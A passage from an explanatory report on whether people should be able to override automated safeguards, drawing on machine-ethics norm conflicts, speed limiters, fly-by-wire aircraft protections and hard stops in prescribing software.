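3. It merges the norms, so that one party's norm can complete another's argument. The manufacturer accepts that being registered in Norway counts as doing business there, and the law applies the GDPR to anyone doing business there. Together these yield a new argument for complying with the GDPR. Here that makes matters worse, and three positions survive.
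4. It applies its own rules about whose norms take precedence. The law outranks the manufacturer when a device collects data, and it outranks the user when there is grave danger. One position remains, which is to obey the law, follow the GDPR and report the threat.

The third step can also end a dispute. Suppose the law forbids crossing a solid line but permits crossing it to pass a cyclist riding below 10 mph, and the manufacturer supplies the norm that a certain radar reading counts as such a cyclist. Only the two norms together give this car permission to pass, and in Jiminy a permission defeats the obligation it conflicts with. The software can then explain its decision by listing the arguments that won and what they defeated.

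If the law contains no such exception, the passenger and the law still disagree at the fourth step, and Liao and colleagues take the ranking used there as given. An earlier version, *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018), describes a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana and must decide whether to call the police. Legality is the highest value in the example, but the outcome still depends on how sets of values are compared. Under one method the house calls the police, and under another calling and not calling tie.

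Finding an answer can also take too long, because the number of possible positions can grow exponentially with each step. For self-driving cars, Liao and colleagues propose using the best answer available when time runs out, so the same dispute could end differently on a slower computer. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) uses Jiminy in a pipeline for software that learns from rewards.

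### Finding conflicts before deployment

Some conflicts can be found at the design stage. SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules take the form "when this happens, do that, unless an exception applies". In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) give the example of a home robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. One rule requires the robot to call emergency services within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another requires it to call within four minutes if the user is lying on the floor. If the user does not agree to that call, the robot must not call for four minutes.

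If the user falls at noon and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off at 12:01, the first rule requires a call by 12:03 and the second forbids one until 12:04. Software that translates the rules into a formal language finds this conflict automatically. A second tool, which examines the whole set of rules, finds a worse problem, which is that the robot would never call on behalf of an unconscious person, because that person cannot agree to anything.

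Calinescu and colleagues repair both faults. The ban on calling now applies only if the user is responsive, so the robot needs a way to check, and it lasts one minute instead of four. The shorter ban leaves time to respond to the smoke alarm, but after a minute no rule stops the robot from calling against the user's wishes, even when there is no smoke. An exception for fire would have protected the user's refusal better. The tools can detect that two rules conflict, but people still have to choose how to fix them.

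The tools can also check a design against its rules. In one design, the robot finished fetching ingredients before it dealt with a fall, and the software produced a sequence of events in which help came after five minutes instead of four. If the people involved cannot agree on the rules, Calinescu and colleagues think the project should stop, and they count that as a good outcome.

Others have extended the approach. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a similar clash between notifying a caregiver and respecting the user's privacy. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes applying the rules while the system is running. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, use fuzzy logic, in which a condition can be partly true, so a rule can apply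 partly. None of this work covers situations that the rules' writers did not foresee.

### Who gets to set the order?

In all three methods somebody supplies the priorities, usually the designer. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, object to designers making automated cars imitate human drivers, because the cars will then speed wherever people usually speed. Traffic law has at least indirect democratic approval, and a company that programs cars to break it systematically is in effect repealing part of it without having been elected to do so.

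Mecacci and colleagues accept some breaches, such as swerving over a solid line to avoid a collision. A human driver may break a rule to avoid a substantial risk if no lawful alternative is reasonably available, the breach is proportionate, and the driver can be called on to justify it. Overtaking the cyclist to save 84 seconds fails that test because nobody is in danger. It might meet the test if the queue behind were becoming dangerous, as several of the experts who judged this scene feared.

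One reply is that designers cannot avoid interpreting the law. The 52 programmers were all trying to apply a speed limit, yet their programs issued anywhere from no tickets to hundreds. This weakens the objection to designers' discretion in general, but it doesn't excuse a company that knows what the law requires and programs the car to do something else.

Regulators could also set the ranking instead of the company. Censi and colleagues say that priorities should ideally come from national regulation after public debate, and a rulebook is precise enough for a regulator to adopt. Developers would still decide whatever the regulator left unranked, including thresholds like the two minutes above. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, points out that regulators and society can also control driving systems by having them updated.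 To do that, they need to know what the cars are doing. Chang and colleagues describe a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. An observer could see that comfort had taken priority, but not whether anyone had decided that it should.

A third reply separates breaking a rule from being punished for it. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), which translates parts of the Highway Code into logic, records a violation first and then checks whether circumstances excuse it. The rule keeps its legal force, and someone has to justify each breach. This answers the worry about accountability better than a ranking that makes the breach the correct action, though a company could still treat the penalties as a running cost.

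Existing law mostly requires compliance and leaves the details to manufacturers. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the system, when active, to comply with the traffic rules of the country where it is driving. A 2019 UN framework document set the same aim for automated vehicles generally, and in June 2026 the UN adopted a framework for driverless vehicles. A duty to comply does not determine which traffic rule should yield when two conflict. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is more tolerant and treats a vehicle as driving legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low.

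Under Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving, a car that could continue only by breaking traffic law must put itself into a low-risk state and propose manoeuvres to a human supervisor, who can approve one. This would help a car stuck behind a double-parked lorry, but not the passenger behind the cyclist, because that car can lawfully carry on at 15 km/h.

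## What happens to speeding when drivers can, or cannot, override a speed limiter?

Speed limiters have been on public roads for years, and researchers have logged how people drive with them. The results are directly relevant to choosing between a soft and a hard limit, but nearly all the trials let drivers override the limiter in some way. The best-known estimate for a limiter without an override therefore comes from a model.

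### What European law requires

The EU has required intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which checks a car's speed against the local limit, in new car models since July 2022 and in every new car since July 2024. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/...* (2021) sets the technical rules and lets manufacturers choose among four kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | When it starts | When it must stop |
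|---|---|---|
| Flashing light and a sound | Light within 1.5 seconds, sound after 3 to 6 | Sound within 5 seconds |
| Flashing light and a pedal that stiffens or vibrates | Light within 1.5 seconds, pedal after 3 to 6 | Pedal within 12 seconds |
| Stiffening pedal alone | Within 1.5 seconds | Within 20 seconds |
| Speed control, which cuts engine power | Within 1.5 seconds | When the driver overrides it |

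The first three are only warnings. A driver who holds a steady 70 km/h on a 50 km/h road hears a sound after three seconds that lasts at most five seconds. The car generally does not have to repeat it until the speed drops below the limit or the limit falls.

Speed control is stronger, but drivers must be able to override it with a deliberate action, such as pressing the accelerator harder. Manufacturers may not require drivers to floor the pedal to override it, although drivers can choose that stricter setting. After an override, the control stays off until the car returns to the limit, the limit drops, or the driver releases the pedal for more than six seconds.

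Drivers can also switch the system off, and it comes back on the next time they start the car. The rules therefore don't allow a limiter that drivers cannot override. They also largely prevent the system from reporting drivers who speed, because it may not store or transmit data on speeding beyond what it needs to work or what other EU vehicle rules require.

The University of Leeds' *Intelligent Speed Assistance required as a mandatory safety feature*, the university's own account of its influence on the law, reports that the carmakers' association lobbied the European Parliament for a system that only warned drivers. Oliver Carsten, who led the Leeds research, wrote to the committee in charge that a limiter that resists the driver would prevent more than four times as many deaths and serious injuries as a warning. The committee voted for the stronger version, a vote Leeds counts as a success.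 Yet the technical rules that followed allow a manufacturer to comply with a light and a few seconds of sound.

Sources disagree about whether ISA is compulsory in Britain. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* says it has been mandatory in new cars in both the EU and the UK since 2024. The RAC, a British motoring organisation, said in July 2024 that it was not mandatory in the UK, in *Intelligent Speed Assistance mandatory on all new cars from Sunday 7 July*. The RAC is probably right, because the mandate is an EU law. The road-safety charity Brake also cites an estimate that Britain could prevent more than 1,700 deaths over 16 years by adopting the EU's vehicle safety rules, which implies that it has not yet done so. The difference matters little to buyers, because the RAC expected manufacturers to leave ISA in cars sold in Britain rather than bear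 the cost of removing it, and has since described warning systems as standard on most new cars.

### What drivers did when they could override

The most detailed trial of an overridable limiter took place in and around Leeds and in Leicestershire. In *ISA-UK*, Carsten, Fowkes and colleagues (2008) analysed 79 drivers who each had a modified car for six months. The limiter was on for all but the first and last months. It held back the throttle at the speed limit and applied the brake if the car went more than 2 percent over. Drivers could override it by pressing a button on the steering wheel or flooring the accelerator, and it came back on when their speed fell below the limit.

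Speeding fell on most kinds of road during the four months the limiter was working and returned afterwards. The limiter mostly slowed the fastest driving to speeds around the limit.

Drivers overrode the limiter most on 70 mph roads, but even there for less than a fifth of the distance. Men, younger drivers and people who had said beforehand that they intended to speed overrode it more than other drivers. Private motorists were more likely than fleet drivers to override it in towns, where there are pedestrians and cyclists, while fleet drivers were more likely to do so on the fastest roads. So the drivers who most needed restraining overrode the limiter most, but every group sped less with it than without it.

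The drivers had answered newspaper advertisements or worked for participating local employers, so they may have been more willing than most drivers to accept a limiter.

### How many fatal crashes would each kind prevent?

Carsten estimated what each kind of ISA would do in Great Britain in a set of slides titled *Why Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) is a must*.

| Kind of ISA | Fewer injury crashes | Fewer serious crashes | Fewer fatal crashes |
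|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory (warns only) | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| Overridable | 12% | 17% | 23% |
| Non-overridable | 29% | 40% | 49% |

The slides don't explain the method, but the injury column matches *Speed Limit Adherence and its Effect on Road Safety and Climate Change* (Carsten, Lai and colleagues, 2008), which used three steps to predict reductions of 2.7, 12.0 and 28.9 percent if every vehicle had the device.

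1. They estimated speeds. For the overridable limiter they used everything the 79 drivers did during the four months. For the non-overridable one they used only the stretches in which drivers had not overridden. The British trial had not tested a system that only warns, so they scaled its effect from a French trial, LAVIA, which had compared the two.
2. They converted speeds into injury crashes, using published relationships between speed and risk and British crash records from 2002 to 2006.
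3. They split the crashes by severity, using an established rule that raises the change in speed to a higher power for worse crashes.

Carsten and Tate describe a rule of this kind in an earlier paper, *Intelligent Speed Adaptation*. If average speed changes from $v_0$ to $v_1$, injury crashes are multiplied by $(v_1/v_0)^2$, serious and fatal crashes together by $(v_1/v_0)^3$, and fatal crashes alone by $(v_1/v_0)^4$. The remaining share of fatal crashes is therefore the square of the remaining share of injury crashes. With a non-overridable limiter, 71.1 percent of injury crashes remain, so about 51 percent of fatal crashes remain (0.711² ≈ 0.51), a reduction of 49 percent. The same calculation gives reductions of 23 percent for the overridable limiter and 5 percent for the advisory one, as on the slide.

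The 49 percent is an estimate, not a count of deaths prevented by real limiters. It depends on the speeds of 79 people, a formula, and the assumption that every vehicle has a limiter with data on every fixed speed limit.

The model's estimate for a non-overridable limiter is also questionable because it uses only the stretches of the trial in which drivers did not override the limiter. Drivers overrode it when they wanted to go faster, so those stretches include a disproportionate amount of driving in which they were content to go slowly or were stuck in traffic. Without an override, they would probably have driven the excluded stretches right at the limit. Excluding them makes driving with a non-overridable limiter look slower and safer than it would be. On the other hand, the trial limiter let cars drift slightly over the limit, which makes a real non-overridable limiter look less effective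 than it would be.

The choice of crash formula affects the predictions even more. In the ISA-UK report, Carsten, Fowkes and colleagues tried three sets of published formulas. For 30 mph roads, the predicted cut in injury crashes from a non-overridable limiter was 40, 64 or 34 percent, depending on the set.

An older model by Carsten and Tate predicted 18 percent fewer fatal crashes from advisory ISA, 19 percent fewer from a limiter that drivers could turn on and off, and 37 percent fewer from one they could not override. By that estimate, an overridable limiter was hardly better than a warning. In both models, removing the override roughly doubles the predicted reduction in deaths.

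Neither model deducts anything for new risks that limiters might create. In a simulator study by Carsten, Fowkes and colleagues, drivers with a non-overridable limiter attempted to overtake less often, but their attempts were worse. With an overridable limiter, drivers learned to turn it off before pulling out, and their overtaking hardly changed. In earlier simulator work that Carsten and Tate describe, drivers with a limiter followed slow cars more closely and accepted smaller gaps when turning at junctions.

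Opponents of hard limits also argue that drivers sometimes need to accelerate out of danger. Carsten and Tate reply by citing a study of near-accidents in which people escaped by accelerating in fewer than 0.5 percent of cases. That study compared conflicts involving pedestrians in Sweden and Jordan, so it is weak evidence about overtaking or joining a motorway.

Despite his own estimates, Carsten recommended the overridable limiter, on the grounds that it best balances safety against what the public will accept.

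### City fleets

New York City has tested a stricter limiter on its own employees. Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues (2024), in *New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation*, studied 270 city vehicles and school buses fitted with a device that stops the vehicle accelerating once it reaches 11 mph over the limit. Drivers cannot turn the device off, but a dashboard button lifts the cap for 15 seconds for emergencies, malfunctions or situations where driving slowly would be dangerous, such as merging onto a highway. Under the definitions used here, this is still a soft limit because drivers can override it, though only briefly.

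The evaluators compared the 60 days before activation with the 60 days after, and matched each vehicle to a similar one without the device. They counted only driving inside the city at 5 mph below the limit or faster, when the driver had a real chance to speed. This was about a fifth of all driving time.

The share of this time that drivers spent more than 11 mph over the limit fell by 64 percent, from 3.17 to 1.14 percent. In the comparison vehicles it rose from 3.13 to 3.43 percent. The two groups diverged only after activation, which is good evidence that the device caused the drop.

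The limiter did not change how much time drivers spent between 0 and 11 mph over the limit. Its fixed 11 mph margin is also proportionally largest where pedestrians are most at risk. It allows 31 mph on a 20 mph street, which is 55 percent over the limit, but only 22 percent over on a 50 mph road. Severe speeding fell by 82 percent on 50 mph roads and by about 50 percent on 25 mph ones. Yahoodik and colleagues suggest testing a proportional margin. At 20 percent, the cap would be 24 mph on 20 mph streets and 60 mph on 50 mph roads.

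Some severe speeding remained because the device does not brake, so a vehicle can exceed the cap while rolling downhill or after entering a zone with a lower limit. Drivers can also exceed the cap by pressing the button, but the evaluation does not report how often they did.

The only counts of override presses come from the first four months, when the pilot covered 50 vehicles. The New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams Announces Results of Successful Pilot Program to Reduce Speeding* (2023) reports about 600 presses in 133,400 miles, or one every 220 miles. Together they allowed at most two and a half hours of uncapped driving. Most came in the early weeks, while drivers were getting used to the device. The city promised to find out what had prompted the presses, but the later evaluation does not address this.

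These drivers may have used the button so little because they were at work in vehicles that their employer tracks in real time. Private motorists would have less reason to avoid using it. The city also dealt with some emergencies by exempting vehicles in advance. Streetsblog New York City's *City Workers Drove Slower in Speed Governor Pilot* reported that first responders' vehicles and those of the mayor's police detail had no limiters.

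Transport for London has required limiters in new buses since 2019, and by August 2024 about 4,500 buses, half the fleet, had one. Yahoodik and colleagues report the agency's results for 20 mph zones on two routes. The share of time buses spent speeding fell from 14.91 to 0.95 percent on one route and from 17.77 to 3.32 percent on the other. The agency later fitted limiters to its other vehicles, which then had 60 percent fewer speeding events per 1,000 miles in 20 mph zones and 89 percent fewer in 60 mph zones. The bus results show that a limiter can reduce ordinary speeding in town, which the margin in New York's limiters still allows.

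Both cities measured speed, not crashes. Any claim about lives saved still has to pass through a formula like Carsten's.

### Limiters for repeat speeders

In the United States, the main push for limiters concerns people with a record of speeding. After a driver with such a record ran a red light at 103 mph and nine people died, federal crash investigators concluded that ISA could prevent similar crashes. In January 2024 they recommended ISA, either warning or limiting, in all new vehicles. A month later, the District of Columbia passed the first American law on the subject. According to Yahoodik and colleagues, it requires a limiter in the vehicles of drivers convicted of speeding or reckless driving. A New York State bill would require one for anyone who gets six speeding tickets in a year.

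Some early evidence comes from New York City, which put limiters in 130 fleet vehicles with a history of speeding-camera tickets or repeated alerts for severe speeding. In the following 30 days, the share of time above the cap fell by 49 percent. Drivers spent slightly more time than before just below the cap, as one would expect if they tend to drive as fast as any limit allows.

Yahoodik and colleagues call these results preliminary. This group had no comparison vehicles, and vehicles that officials choose because they have been fast are likely to slow down somewhat even without a limiter. A city employee also drives the vehicle the city provides, whereas a convicted driver may be able to borrow somebody else's.

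The RAC wants a similar scheme in Britain. Its campaign, *Stop Excessive Speeders*, is based on the finding that more than 4,000 people are still driving with 12 or more penalty points for speeding, normally enough for a ban. In a survey, 86 percent of drivers supported new measures against excessive speeders, though the question was not specifically about limiters. The British government's Road Safety Strategy covers advisory ISA but not limiters for repeat offenders, an omission the RAC has criticised.

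All these programmes have to decide how freely drivers can override the limiter. Carsten and Tate mention a limiter that would allow only a set number of bursts of speed per hour or per stretch of road. New York's fleet managers can remotely change a single vehicle's settings if its driver misuses the override button. In the scheme the RAC favours, drivers can override the limiter only in defined emergencies, and the device logs each use for later review.

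The New York button would do little for the driver with a seriously ill passenger. Each press lasts 15 seconds, in which a car at 70 km/h covers about 290 metres, so a five-kilometre trip to hospital would take about 17 presses. The 11 mph margin would help far more, since it allows about 68 km/h on a 50 km/h road without any press, but it would also let impatient drivers go that fast. A short override suits brief dangers such as merging. For longer emergencies, a log that somebody reviews works better, because the driver can speed up at once and must justify it afterwards.

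### When the car has the limit wrong

To gain EU approval, an ISA system must identify the correct limit for 90 percent of the distance in a road test, and for at least 80 percent on each of three types of road. A car can therefore show the wrong limit on a fifth of its urban distance and still pass. The system also doesn't have to account for rules such as a country's lower default limit in bad weather.

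Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation that supplies ratings to insurers, argued in 2026 that this test measures the wrong thing. Its engineers drove an MG ZS, a BMW i5 and a Tesla Model Y for just over 4,500 miles, Auto Express reported. They scored each car by distance and again wherever the limit changed, allowing two seconds for the car to respond. The MG was correct for 91.3 percent of the distance and the BMW for 98.39 percent. Where the limit changed, Autocar reported, they were correct 74.3 and 90.3 percent of the time. The cars also displayed limits that do not exist in Britain, such as 15 and 100 mph.

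The MG missed about 26 percent of the changes in the speed limit but showed the wrong limit for only 9 percent of the distance. Either it usually corrected itself well before the next change, or most of its mistakes came on short stretches. Three cars are a small sample, though Thatcham estimates that their systems represent a tenth of those in new cars.

If the car reads the speed limit as lower than it is, a warning system beeps unnecessarily and a soft limit makes the driver push harder on the pedal, but the driver cannot override a hard limit. A car that mistakes a 70 mph road for a 30 mph one would hold the driver to 30 among traffic moving at more than twice that speed. This might last only a few hundred metres, but at the end of a slip road that may be enough to cause a crash. Thatcham warns that misread limits can already cause harsh braking or acceleration in cars whose cruise control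 follows them. If the car reads the limit as higher than it is, the limiter merely fails to enforce the real one.

In New York, elevated and parallel roads caused satellite positioning errors, and the devices sometimes applied a service road's limit to a vehicle on the main road beside it. If the system treats a 50 mph road as a 25 mph one, it caps the vehicle at 36 mph. Each press of the override button lasts 15 seconds, or about 335 metres at 50 mph, so a driver would need to press it about five times a mile to keep up with traffic. To address this, the city redrew the problem areas by hand. Yahoodik and colleagues advise other fleets to look for such places before switching the limiters on.

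A fleet manager can do that for one city, but carmakers would have to do it for a continent and keep it up as limits change. The EU rules require them to keep the system accurate for 14 years after a vehicle is built and, where it relies on a map, to supply free updates at least annually for the first seven. A limiter that drivers cannot override would need at least this much upkeep. A map that is right 90 percent of the time is adequate if drivers can ignore the system, but if they cannot, it could hold a car to the wrong speed for two miles of a 20-mile commute every morning.

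### Do drivers accept it?

Surveys suggest that strong limiters have more support than manufacturers feared. In a national American survey of 1,802 drivers that Yahoodik and colleagues describe, 63.8 percent would accept a system that only warned them, 50 percent a pedal that pushed back, and 51.5 percent a limiter that prevented speeding. Respondents were thus no more opposed to a system that stopped them from speeding than to one that only resisted. However, they were judging hypothetical systems, and frequent speeders were the least favorable.

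Drivers seem to accept speed limiters more after using them. In the ISA-UK trial, drivers' ratings of the limiter dipped at first and then rose, and at the end 56 percent approved of compulsory fitting in all new vehicles. They felt safer in most situations, but more frustrated and at greater risk where they would otherwise have sped, such as on a motorway in light traffic. Drivers who most intended to speed were again the most resistant. Davis (2024), in *Acceptance of Intelligent Speed Adaptation to UK vehicles*, a briefing for Scottish policymakers, concludes that systems should be voluntary and overridable, and that public acceptance should come before any requirement to fit or use them.

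Drivers who accept ISA in a survey may still switch it off. Carsten argued that drivers should not have to turn it on for each journey, because those who need it most would leave it off. The EU rule follows the same logic by turning ISA back on at every start, so anyone who doesn't want it must switch it off each time. Thatcham fears that drivers will do so if the car keeps showing the wrong limit, though it tested only the cars and not how drivers responded.

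American safety ratings may accept the weaker form of speed limiter. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body whose ratings influence what carmakers fit, published a draft, *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026), meant to balance effectiveness with what consumers will accept. Under the draft, the institute would rate cars on whether the system is available when the car starts, how it displays the limit and how it warns the driver.

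## When does an override right make people safer?

In Carsten's models, speed limiters without an override prevented more deaths than those with one, but they also hold a car back when the map is wrong or the driver has a real emergency. A small model shows how the balance between these effects depends on how often operators use an override well.

### A model of the trade-off

Suppose operators sometimes try to override a safeguard. Let $p$ be the share of those attempts that are justified, either because the safeguard is mistaken or because the situation is one its rule did not foresee. Each justified override avoids an amount of harm $B$, and each unjustified one causes an amount $C$. Under a hard limit every attempt fails, so its value is zero. If operators can override freely, the average gain per attempt is

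$$V_{\text{free}} = pB - (1-p)C$$

A free override therefore beats a hard limit only if $pB$ exceeds $(1-p)C$. A soft limit deters some attempts. If it deters a share $s$ of the unjustified ones and a share $t$ of the justified ones, the average gain is

$$V_{\text{soft}} = p(1-t)B - (1-p)(1-s)C$$

In an invented example, one override attempt in ten is justified ($p = 0.1$), a justified override avoids 5 units of harm, and an unjustified one causes 1. A free override has an average net benefit of 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 units per attempt, worse than a hard limit, which blocks every attempt and so scores 0. A soft limit that deters 80 percent of unjustified attempts and 10 percent of justified ones does better than either, at 0.45 − 0.18 = 0.27. With the same harms, a free override beats the hard limit only if more than about 17 percent of attempts are justified, while this soft limit beats it if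 just over 4 percent are.

The soft limit scores best only because it deters selectively. If it deterred 80 percent of both kinds of attempt, it would score −0.08. A soft limit that deters both kinds equally always scores between a hard limit and a free override, so it is never the best choice. Designers therefore need an obstacle that stops most people who lack a good reason to override but not those who have one.

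In the model, the number of attempts is fixed, but people respond to a limit by looking for ways around it. The model also uses average harms, which can hide rare disasters, the main concern in aviation.

### Aircraft that limit their pilots

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces and can therefore hold the aircraft within set limits whatever the pilot does. Airbus introduced this protection for all its airliners' critical operating limits, largely with the A320 in 1988, and according to Airbus (2023) it has been standard on every Airbus programme since. Normally an Airbus pilot cannot exceed the limits on pitch, bank or load factor, which is the force on the wings as a multiple of the aircraft's weight.

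According to Airways Magazine, Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners, starting with the 777, let pilots exceed the aircraft's design limits in an emergency. Near the edge of the safe range, the pilot feels a "soft stop" in the controls and gets visual and spoken warnings.

Pilots made the case for Boeing's approach in Aviation Today (1999). They argued that a crew about to hit a mountain might need to pull 5 G, twice what the hard limit allows. Captain Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who worked for the American pilots' union, accepted that more than 3.8 G could damage the structure but said that hitting the ground would damage it more. Supporters also cite crews who saved their aircraft by pulling well over 2.5 G, such as the crew of a China Airlines 747 that went out of control at high speed in 1985.

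Those examples include only overrides that worked. A pilot can also pull too hard and break an aircraft that would have cleared the mountain. A hard limit has an advantage in the same emergency, because the pilot can pull the stick all the way back at once and let the computers apply the most load the aircraft can safely take. Since $B$ and $C$ are both the loss of an aircraft, a free override is safer than a hard limit only if pilots who override are right more than half the time, and nobody has enough cases to measure how often they are.

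These arguments depend on the computers having accurate data about what the aircraft is doing. Several accidents and near-accidents began when the data were inaccurate. The critical measurement was usually the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle is too steep, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the protection pushes the nose down.

On 7 October 2008 the flight computers wrongly put Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 cruising at 37,000 feet on its way to Perth, into a dive. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), traces the fault to one of three units that supply flight data. The computers normally averaged the first two angle-of-attack readings and compared them with the third. If either of the first two strayed, they used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. The faulty unit produced false spikes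 1.2 seconds apart, which this method could not handle. The dive threw almost everyone without a seat belt against the ceiling. Together with a milder dive less than three minutes later, it injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board.

An override would have done little for the injured passengers. The first command to dive lasted less than two seconds, hardly long enough for a pilot to realise that the computer was wrong. The software flaw had caused such a dive only once in more than 28 million flight hours, and Airbus then redesigned the software to remove it. Seat belts would have prevented many of the injuries.

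A Lufthansa crew had much longer to react on 5 November 2014, when their Airbus A321 was climbing near Pamplona. According to the *Interim Report* (2015) by BFU, the German accident investigators, the co-pilot noticed something odd in the speed display and disconnected the autopilot. The aircraft then began to descend and lost 4,000 feet. More than one angle-of-attack probe had become blocked, and BFU found that normal stick movements could not stop the protection from acting on the false readings.

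AeroInside's *Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao on Nov 5th 2014* describes how the crew overrode a hard limit in the flight controls. Maintenance staff on the ground first suggested switching off one of the three air data units, but that had no effect. Twelve minutes later they worked out that two of the readings were frozen and suggested switching off a different unit. That put the aircraft into a mode with fewer protections, and the pilots no longer had to keep pulling the nose up. (According to the BFU summary, the crew switched off two units, not one.) So an Airbus pilot can override a hard limit by cutting off its data, but this crew needed altitude, time and advice from the ground to find out how.

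Boeing generally prefers limits that pilots can override, but a worse version of this failure still occurred on the 737 MAX. A function called MCAS pushed the nose down when a single angle-of-attack sensor indicated too steep an angle, and it started again after the pilots corrected it. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Pilots could cut power to the system with a pair of switches, but Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals before the first crash. The second crew used the switches but then could not trim the aircraft by hand. Having an override was not enough for crews who had only minutes to diagnose the fault and recover.

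### The F-16's off switch

The US Air Force fits its F-16 fighters with a system that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. Such crashes are the main cause of F-16 deaths, and they often happen because hard manoeuvres have left the pilot disoriented or unconscious. The designers first let pilots override the system at any time, because pilots insisted on final authority. According to a catalogue of aviation hazards by NLR, the Dutch aerospace laboratory, they changed their minds after finding in tests that a pilot who moved the stick the wrong way for 0.3 seconds during a pull-up could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of height.

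The revised system ignores the pilot's roll and yaw commands during a recovery. The pilot can still pull up harder, or switch the system off with a paddle on the stick or by pushing the stick forward with 19 pounds of force. Pilots can therefore take over deliberately, but not through a small, panicked movement. The earlier version blended the pilot's commands with the computer's, so a moment of confusion spoiled the recovery even though the pilot had not chosen to take over.

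The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, puts the count at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The system needs no action from the pilot, as Defence Blog notes, so it also protects pilots who have lost consciousness and could not override it.

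### Hard stops in prescribing

Hospitals have tested hard limits more directly, because their prescribing software can treat similar patients' orders differently and record what happens. In the best-known experiment, published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tried to stop doctors at two Philadelphia hospitals from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed.

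The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to one of two systems. One was the existing system, which relied on a pharmacist. In the other, software blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. Penn Medicine, the university health system where Strom worked, calls this a "nearly hard stop", which in this report's terms is a strong soft limit.

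After an alert, clinicians facing the near-hard stop gave up the order 57.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.5 percent in the other group. The near-hard stop therefore prevented roughly half of the orders that would otherwise have gone ahead.

The university's ethics board ended the trial after six months because four patients in the near-hard-stop group had not received a drug when they needed it. None came to harm. According to *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025), some got the antibiotic late and others had their warfarin stopped inadvertently. Strom noted the irony that the same board had first rejected the study because it thought the near-hard stop would obviously work and that withholding it from the comparison group would therefore be unethical.

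The trial counted an alert as a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, even if the patient needed it. The 57.2 percent shows how strongly the stop deterred orders, but it doesn't separate unjustified orders from justified ones, and the model requires a figure for each. Some orders were certainly justified. About 300 patients a year still received the two drugs together at these hospitals, and Strom said this was sometimes warranted, as with some HIV patients. The hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call the doctor whenever somebody ordered both.

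### How often are doctors right to override?

Reviews of ordinary prescribing alerts give estimates of $p$ that vary widely. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, collected 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46.2 and 96.2 percent of alerts. Pharmacists, doctors or nurses judged whether the overrides were appropriate, usually by checking the doctor's reasons against guidelines and patients' records.

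| Type of alert | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 63.4–100% |
| Dose | 43.9–88.8% |
| Kidney function | 27–87.5% |
| Risks for older patients | 14.3–57% |
| Interaction between drugs | 0–95% |

At the lowest figure for allergy alerts, a hard limit would be safer than a free override only if an unjustified override did at least 1.7 times as much harm as a justified one avoided. At the lowest figure for kidney alerts, a free override would be safer only if a justified override avoided at least 2.7 times as much harm as an unjustified one caused. For interaction alerts, the range is too wide to help a hospital that has not studied its own alerts.

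One study in the review also measured harm. Patients suffered 16.5 drug-related harms per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. If the patients were otherwise alike, each inappropriate override added about 0.14 harms, which is an estimate of $C$. The study does not estimate $B$, which would require knowing what would have happened if the computer had blocked the appropriate orders. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, from the American health research agency AHRQ, concludes that prescribing software reduces errors but that its net benefit is also hard to estimate, because studies usually report benefits and harms separately.

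Bell and colleagues reviewed 69 studies of alerts, 58 of which found that prescribing improved. The randomised trials, which were better designed, found an improvement less often (8 of 13) than the studies that compared periods before and after a change (50 of 56). Only 11 studies reported what happened to patients. Seven of those found a benefit, and one found a rise in surgical infections.

In a recent comparison at one hospital, a hard stop appears to have worked better than a soft one. Sonia, Dzieniszewski and colleagues (2026), in *Head-to-Head Comparison of “Soft Stop” and “Hard Stop” alerts*, studied tests for *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that causes diarrhoea. Of 89 patients who tested positive, 35 had recently taken laxatives, which also cause diarrhoea. The hospital first used a message telling doctors not to order the test for such patients, and for six months a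 physician contacted everyone who ignored it. The infection rate did not change. When the software blocked these tests, the rate fell significantly.

However, the infection rate in this study counts positive tests, so blocking tests can lower it even if just as many patients are infected. American hospitals also face financial penalties for high rates. The published summary does not report how many infected patients were diagnosed late because of the hard stop, and without that number the study cannot show that patients were safer. It also compares successive periods with no control group, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed to the drop.

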